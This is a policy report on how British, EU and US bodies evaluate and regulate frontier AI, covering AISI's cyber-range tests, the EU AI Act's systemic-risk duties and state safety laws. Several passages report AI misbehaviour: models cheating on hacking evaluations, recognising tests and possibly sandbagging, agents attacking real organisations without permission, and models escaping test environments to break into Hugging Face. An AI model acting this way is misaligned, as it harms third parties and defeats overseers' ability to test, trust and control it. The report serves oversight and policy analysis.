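British ministers have so far asked AI developers to show restraint but have not required it. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation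 on AI developers". A duty to report serious incidents was only under consideration, and she thought it might apply to operators of essential services instead of AI companies.

Developers still give AISI their models before release. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, just before the model's release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI may have learned the result sooner, but it became public about two weeks after the release, too late for outsiders to use it in arguing about whether the model should be released.

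The press has estimated AISI's budget at six to eight times CAISI's, which would be roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024.

### Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones"

AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. In narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. In cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it must link dozens of steps into a complete attack.

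In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on both narrow tasks and a cyber range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on expert-level narrow tasks 73 percent of the time. A year earlier, no model had completed one. The range was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. The attack ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

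Mythos Preview had ten attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens of text in each. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did three times, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the failure was weak evidence of how well the model could attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

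AISI concluded, as it later did for Kimi K3, that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. Because the range was undefended, the test could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

Concern about Mythos Preview helped lead to an executive order in Washington. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* describes the British government's open letter to businesses of April 15, in which the cabinet minister Liz Kendall cited AISI's results and urged company boards to discuss cyber risks regularly and rehearse their response to an attack.

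### The Zero Energy test

By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike "The Last Ones," Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find.

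Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range with separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated malware protection. Each model started on an attacker's computer connected to the network, but had no login details. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research system's main administrator. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal and no internet access.

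| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, is quoted as saying in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

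Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a true success rate below about 78 percent at 95 percent confidence, but only for the network as AISI built it, which contained an error. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. More runs would not correct for this, because the misconfiguration is present in every run. AISI plans to fix the error and to test models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

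The mistake is also fairly realistic. AISI's own review had missed it, and ordinary companies misconfigure their networks too.

Other conditions also favored the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking and had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The machines lacked recent security updates, and no human or AI was defending them. However, Help Net Security reports that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

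The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His expert judgment is useful, but it draws on what the NCSC knows about British companies' security as well as on the test.

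OpenAI already rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking under its own safety policy, according to Diario TI. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below that level, so AISI's results divide the three models the same way OpenAI's ratings do.

### Trends in hacking and biology

AISI tracks progress by estimating the length of hacking tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length, called the time horizon, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer estimate implies that the time horizon multiplies by almost six each year, compared with about 2.8 under the earlier one.

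AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. The test is becoming too easy to measure these models well, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

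AISI's main biology figures are older and come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on research into more than 30 systems. Non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

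The fivefold figure is worrying, but the ratio alone doesn't show what share of people succeeded. An increase from 1 percent to 5 percent and one from 15 percent to 75 percent would both be fivefold. Also, someone who writes a feasible plan may not be able to carry it out.

As part of its biology work in October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but warned that fine-tuning the models might undo the protection.

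### Turning a score into a legal threshold

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models AISI had tested by summer 2026 had a hacking time horizon of roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million tokens. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the test takes an expert 12 hours. If a law restricted any model with a horizon of eight hours or more, it would cover these models only if they were tested with the larger budget.

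The token budget matters just as much on "The Last Ones". AISI found that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that Mythos Preview failed all ten attempts.

A legal threshold would therefore need a fixed budget as well as a score. The sensible budget is what a determined attacker could afford, which is probably well above the $168 that a typical successful run on Zero Energy cost. A regulator that could pay only for smaller tests might set a lower limit as a safety margin. In the example, the limit would have to be about one-seventh of the ability that worried the regulator, and lower still to allow for better prompts and tools. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing, so the margin might soon be too small.

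The law would also have to say how many attempts testers must run and how many must succeed. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If the testers had run only five of those attempts, they would have had an even chance of seeing no success. Kimi K3 would meet a threshold of one success in ten attempts, but not one of success in most attempts. The lower threshold makes more sense for attacks that a criminal can easily repeat without anyone noticing. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

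A regulator would also need to retest a model after important updates, even if its name stayed the same. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. If a model counted as unsafe when it succeeded in most attempts, the first version would have passed and the newer one would have failed. Chance could easily explain a difference of three successes, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower three times.

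The hardest part would be connecting the score to harm. Officials cannot work out how many hospitals a model endangers from its ability to recover an administrator's password on a fictional network. They would need evidence from real networks with working defenses, tested with the owners' permission, as well as estimates of how many attackers could get past the model's safeguards and how much damage a successful attack would do. In April AISI said it would track how AI-assisted security tests perform on real systems, which could supply some of this evidence. A legislature might reasonably set a precautionary limit before that evidence is available, but the number would be a political judgment about acceptable risk.

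### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. Anthropic has found that its models sometimes recognize a test and change their behavior, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. When this happens, the test result is weaker evidence of what the model would do in real use. Anthropic has also warned that a model might hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test.

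For hacking ability, this casts more doubt on failures than on successes, because a model that recovers the password on Zero Energy has the skill to do so, whatever it believes about its surroundings. A model that refuses to attack a simulated company, however, might not refuse when it thinks nobody is checking, so good behavior is harder to interpret.

Successes need checking too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A final score can therefore be too high unless testers also read the record of how the model achieved it.

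### What AISI does not publish

The 2025 trends report gives combined results to show the general direction of progress, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It is therefore a poor guide to the biological risk from any particular model. AISI also keeps some findings internal for a time. It did not publish its 2025 measurements of the gap between open and closed models until July 2026.

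Some of this is justified, since detailed biology results could help someone cause harm. AISI also depends on companies to give it access to unreleased models, so it has a practical reason to protect their confidential information. It has been more open about its own mistakes, and published an incident report after AI agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organizations without permission.

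## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception, it must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules and to have a model taken off the market. But no EU rule sets a numerical limit beyond which a model is too dangerous to release, and developers mostly choose those limits themselves.

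### How a model enters the category

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. A developer based outside the EU must first appoint a representative within it. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

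A general-purpose model has systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with one another and doesn't include harm, so the most advanced models would qualify even if every frontier model were harmless. The standard also rises over time, so a model that met it in 2024 could fall well short today.

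Article 51 lets the Commission judge capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, but names none. Its compute rule is much easier to apply, because it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The procedure that follows is in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company that has firmly planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to give notice before training starts.
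2. With the notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics".
3. If the developer doesn't prove its point, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the category.
4. If a developer never gives notice, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer has to base its argument on what the model can do. The maker of a large but mediocre model could submit benchmark results showing how far the model trails the leading ones. Strong safeguards alone would probably not be enough.

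### Designation below the compute threshold

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that supports its work under the Act. It then decides whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, using seven criteria in Annex XIII. They appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and on the website of the Swedish consultancy Springflod:

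- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there can use the model
- the number of registered end-users

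The last two criteria measure how widely a model is used. They are reasonable criteria for systemic risk because a fault in a widely used model can affect many businesses at once, but wide use is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Annex XIII sets no minimum benchmark score and gives no weights for combining the criteria, so a developer below the compute threshold can't tell in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

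Six months after a model is designated, its developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Without the list, outsiders can't tell which models the Commission counts or whether any developer has won an exception.

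The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months, but the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the threshold of 10^25. The Commission can change this number through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to block one.

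### The four duties

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
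- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Developers that publish their model's weights have the same four duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation rules, but not if they have systemic risk. By contrast, the US framework of August 2026 reportedly excludes open models.

The duty to report incidents is less clear. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in by an AI agent that only looked around a company's server and left might not meet this definition. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly fill the gap by also counting a model's theft of its own parameters as a serious incident.

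### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more practical detail than the Act on how to carry out these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that relies on neither it nor a formal European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

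Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much protection signing the Code provides. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code creates a presumption that the developer meets the Act's requirements. Article 55 grants this presumption only to developers that follow a formal European standard. Others can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but this may leave the Commission more room to disagree.

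The Commission published its first full list of signatories in August 2025, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It names four dangers they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recounts that this list was a compromise between people in the negotiations who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. The Code's appendix includes fundamental rights among its broader kinds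 of risk, but they barely figure in the four named dangers except under manipulation.

A company that signs the chapter has to write a safety framework. For each danger, it sets measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do and decides which it will accept. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, explains that the company must set its limits in advance so that it can't relax them when it wants to release a model.

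Before a release, the company assesses the model against those tiers and estimates how far its safeguards reduce the risk. The company must also calculate a safety margin to allow for gaps in the tests and for users who get past the safeguards, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. It can release the model if it finds all the risks acceptable. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report on its assessment before the model reaches the market and repeat the risk assessment at least every 12 months.

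The evaluations must draw out what a model can do in practice, including as part of a larger system. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Code also lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk. The Code included this risk a year before hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face.

The evaluation group METR (2025) published a template for companies writing a framework under the Code, which includes a section on independent external assessors. Like the auditors under the White House accord, these assessors can catch bad testing but do little about a company that tolerates too much risk.

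### Why there is no common danger line

The Code requires a company to set limits, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one developer refuses to release any model that completes "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, even once in ten attempts, while another sets its limit at six. Both limits are measurable and could be set in advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which first completed the attack in three of ten attempts, would be too dangerous for the first developer but acceptable to the second.

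The EU thus publishes a trigger for extra duties and a process for managing risk, but no numerical line for unacceptable danger.

Companies don't have complete freedom, however. Signatories of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognize that they will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art. The Commission can also conduct its own investigation of a model, and an unreasonably generous limit would be a good reason to do so.

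*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the Code for requiring risk tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk without enough guidance on applying them in practice. The criticism is fair, but the gap is hard to avoid when nobody knows how to convert test scores into expected harm. A single fixed threshold could also be out of date within months. The Commission could at least publish a common set of tests and ask each company to state its thresholds on those tests. Outsiders could then see which companies tolerate the most risk.

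### How systemic risk differs from national-security risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market. That effect can come from the model's wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the companies that build on the model.

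Systemic risk overlaps with national-security risk, since weapons and cyberattacks threaten public security. It also includes harms that do not endanger any country's defenses, such as those from a model that manipulated millions of shoppers. However, it is narrower in that the Annex XIII criteria do not mention the nationality of a model's users or whether a government trusts its developer. The Commission could not have used them to designate Claude for the Pentagon's reason, that Anthropic might train it to refuse military tasks.

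National security remains the responsibility of the member states. A European defense ministry that wanted to keep a model off its networks would act under its own country's law. The Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are "exclusively" for military, defense or national-security purposes. A company can't use this exemption for the commercial version of its model just because an army has bought another version.

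The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

A company may lose the second exclusion by using an unreleased model internally. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer that used an unreleased frontier model to run part of its business could therefore have duties under the Act before release. A developer that only tested the model would have a better claim to the exclusion.

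### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now has several enforcement powers, which it exercises through its AI Office.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To assess whether the company complies | Handing over documents and answering questions |
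| Evaluation | The documents are not enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk | Tests by the AI Office or independent experts |
| New safeguards | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk | Reducing the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Limiting access to the model or taking it off the market |
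| Interim measures | An urgent risk of serious damage, and initial evidence of a breach | A possible ban on offering the model before formal proceedings begin |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The percentage gives the higher maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the Act, the Commission "requests" new safeguards or a recall, but it can fine a company that ignores the request.

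The Act is vaguest about the evidence needed for its most severe measure, a recall. The Commission needs an evaluation that has raised serious concern before it can ask for new safeguards, but the text requires only that a recall be necessary and appropriate. EU judges would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a recall, but the Act does not specify what that evidence would be.

The AI Office differs most clearly from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute in its power to evaluate models without the developer's consent. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, sets out the details. The Commission can demand the same access that the company's employees have, including access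 to the source code and the weights. It can also make the company turn off logging of the testers' activity so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. When it hires outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

These evaluations are not a routine step before every release. The articles on systemic risk do not require a developer that has notified the Commission to wait for its approval, and the AI Office could read a Model Report and take no action.

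Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then see the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read unredacted versions of those and most other documents in the case, but not the Commission's internal papers. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

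The Commission can impose an interim ban before the company has received any preliminary findings. That may be necessary in an emergency, but it would put the company under heavy pressure to settle. In a formal settlement, the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first big test of these powers may come from the accidents of summer 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital technology, convened the scientific panel. Punto Informatico reports that, on the panel's advice, the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

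The Commission sent each company two requests and received their answers on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

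The companies could plausibly defend themselves by citing the exclusion for testing before release. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

This is sensible as policy, since hacking harms its victims whether or not the model was on sale. The legal text gives it less support. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a trial conducted to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, which fits a planned experiment much better than an accident.

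The Commission has at least two other arguments. The exclusion covers only work done before a model reaches the market, so it would not cover a test of a model already on sale. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development", and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could argue in response that Article 55 does not apply to a model until its release. The EU's courts have not yet settled the question.

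If the Commission won, it would establish that the companies had assessed or controlled their risks badly. It would not need to decide what level of capability should rule out releasing a model. The proceedings could still cause a political fight, because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Cost, delay and gaps in the compute trigger

To comply, a developer has to spend time and money writing a framework, running evaluations, preparing a report for each new model, and continuing to check for risks after release. The usual reply is that a company able to train such a model can afford this. Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would need about seven million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $14 million, excluding researchers' pay.

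This answer works well for Google or OpenAI, but less well for a small company that has spent most of its money on one model. Its evaluations may cost nearly as much as a large competitor's, and more small companies will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Most businesses that only adapt someone else's model avoid these costs, because the European Commission says that a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

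The Act probably does little to delay new models, because developers control the timing of their own tests and do not need permission to release a model. A more serious criticism is that the Act works too slowly when something goes wrong. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and formal proceedings might not begin until January. The Commission could use interim measures in an emergency, but its ordinary procedure is slow compared with the pace at which developers release new models.

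The compute threshold covers some models that are no longer at the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is still presumed to match the most advanced models because of its training compute. Meta could contest this presumption, and the Commission could raise the threshold. Neither is difficult, and a mistaken presumption does limited harm because it doesn't take a model off the market.

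Dangerous models below the threshold are a bigger problem. The Act lets the Commission designate general-purpose models under Annex XIII, which is a reasonable solution as long as the Commission learns about them in time. But it cannot designate a specialized model that falls outside the definition of "general-purpose", however dangerous it is.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines this gap using ESM3, a model for designing proteins. It argues that the definition is ambiguous for biological models, even though ESM3 meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk and the Code treats biological weapons as a main concern. Biden's executive order avoided the problem by setting a separate, much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

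The Commission could argue that designing many kinds of protein counts as a wide range of tasks, but a developer could reply that it is one specialty. The Commission can change the compute threshold or the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, but changing the definition of a general-purpose model would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act again.

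## US state laws and proposals in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect a year later. All three define catastrophic harm numerically, but each developer decides which abilities make a model dangerous, and no state can block a model for having them. In Congress, one bill would let the Commerce Secretary temporarily suspend a dangerous model. None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

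### One template in three states

The three states' laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

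California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York weakened its law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) give the dates the New York and Illinois governors signed their states' laws.

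| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (amended version) | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
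| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A large developer must publish a document, called a framework, explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased weights from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security, but it normally has to describe what it removed and why.

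Smaller companies above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. But the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a startup with a huge training run and little revenue could miss a reporting deadline without risking a fine under those clauses. The fines are modest even for large developers, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue.

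From January 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid large developers from building, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Neither law lets officials reject a statement because a model is too capable.

### The harm the states define

California's definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also appears almost word for word in the other two laws. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

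- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This limit is much more specific than Biden's phrase about "substantially" lowering the barrier to weapons. But it covers only the size of the harm, so a developer still has to estimate how likely a model is to cause it. Suppose a company estimates that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion in damage. The damage would be far above the limit, but the laws do not specify whether that probability is high enough to make the risk "material".

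The hacking clause is also narrower than the federal government's concern. It applies when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover a criminal who directs each step of an attack and uses the model only to write code. Amazon's researchers worried the White House by getting Fable 5 to write that kind of code.

The laws set a better baseline for judging how much help a model adds than the Fable 5 debate did. They exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't discount dangerous information from its own model on the grounds that a competitor's model already provides it.

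### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Each framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The states do not set those thresholds or name a test. The RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a description "in detail" but sets no minimum either.

A published threshold still has legal force, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty. But a company with a precise framework has more commitments it could be penalized for breaking than one with a vague framework. A developer can also loosen a threshold, release a model, and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. It must publish its risk assessment for the model by the release date, though, which may make a sudden change harder to hide.

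New York could go further. Its new office can write rules requiring more reporting. A bill from Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also introduced the RAISE amendment, would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill was in committee in May 2026. If it passes, a state agency might set the kind of threshold that the federal government has kept secret.

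### Stolen weights, escaped models and audits

The states' definition of a reportable incident leaves out some events that would concern national-security officials. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, that clause would not require the developer to report the theft.

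Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the models were above the compute threshold, OpenAI might have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face to California under this clause. The break-in alone probably would not have required a report, because it caused no known injuries.

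All three states keep incident reports out of public records. They plan to publish yearly summaries without company names, starting in California on January 1, 2027. State officials can share the reports with the federal government, so federal agencies could learn far more through these laws than the public does.

Only Illinois requires an annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

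These rules are firmer than the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor but includes little about the auditor's independence. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. A company with a reckless threshold could therefore still pass, as it could under the accord, but an informed outsider would at least see the threshold and the company's conduct.

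### The main proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The Senate bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a classified testing program at the Energy Department. The department could demand their code, training data and weights. Anyone who released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

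The bill penalizes developers for refusing to participate but sets no score that a system must reach, so a developer whose system performed badly could still release it after giving the department what it asked for. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so it is unclear whether officials could delay a release by prolonging them. Its definition of loss of control includes any behavior contrary to a system's instructions, which would cover many ordinary software faults.

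The Energy Department would report its results to the developer and, within 360 days, give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. That plan could include licensing. The department would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill makes sense as a way to gather evidence before writing a permanent law, but it does much less to help a company plan its next release.

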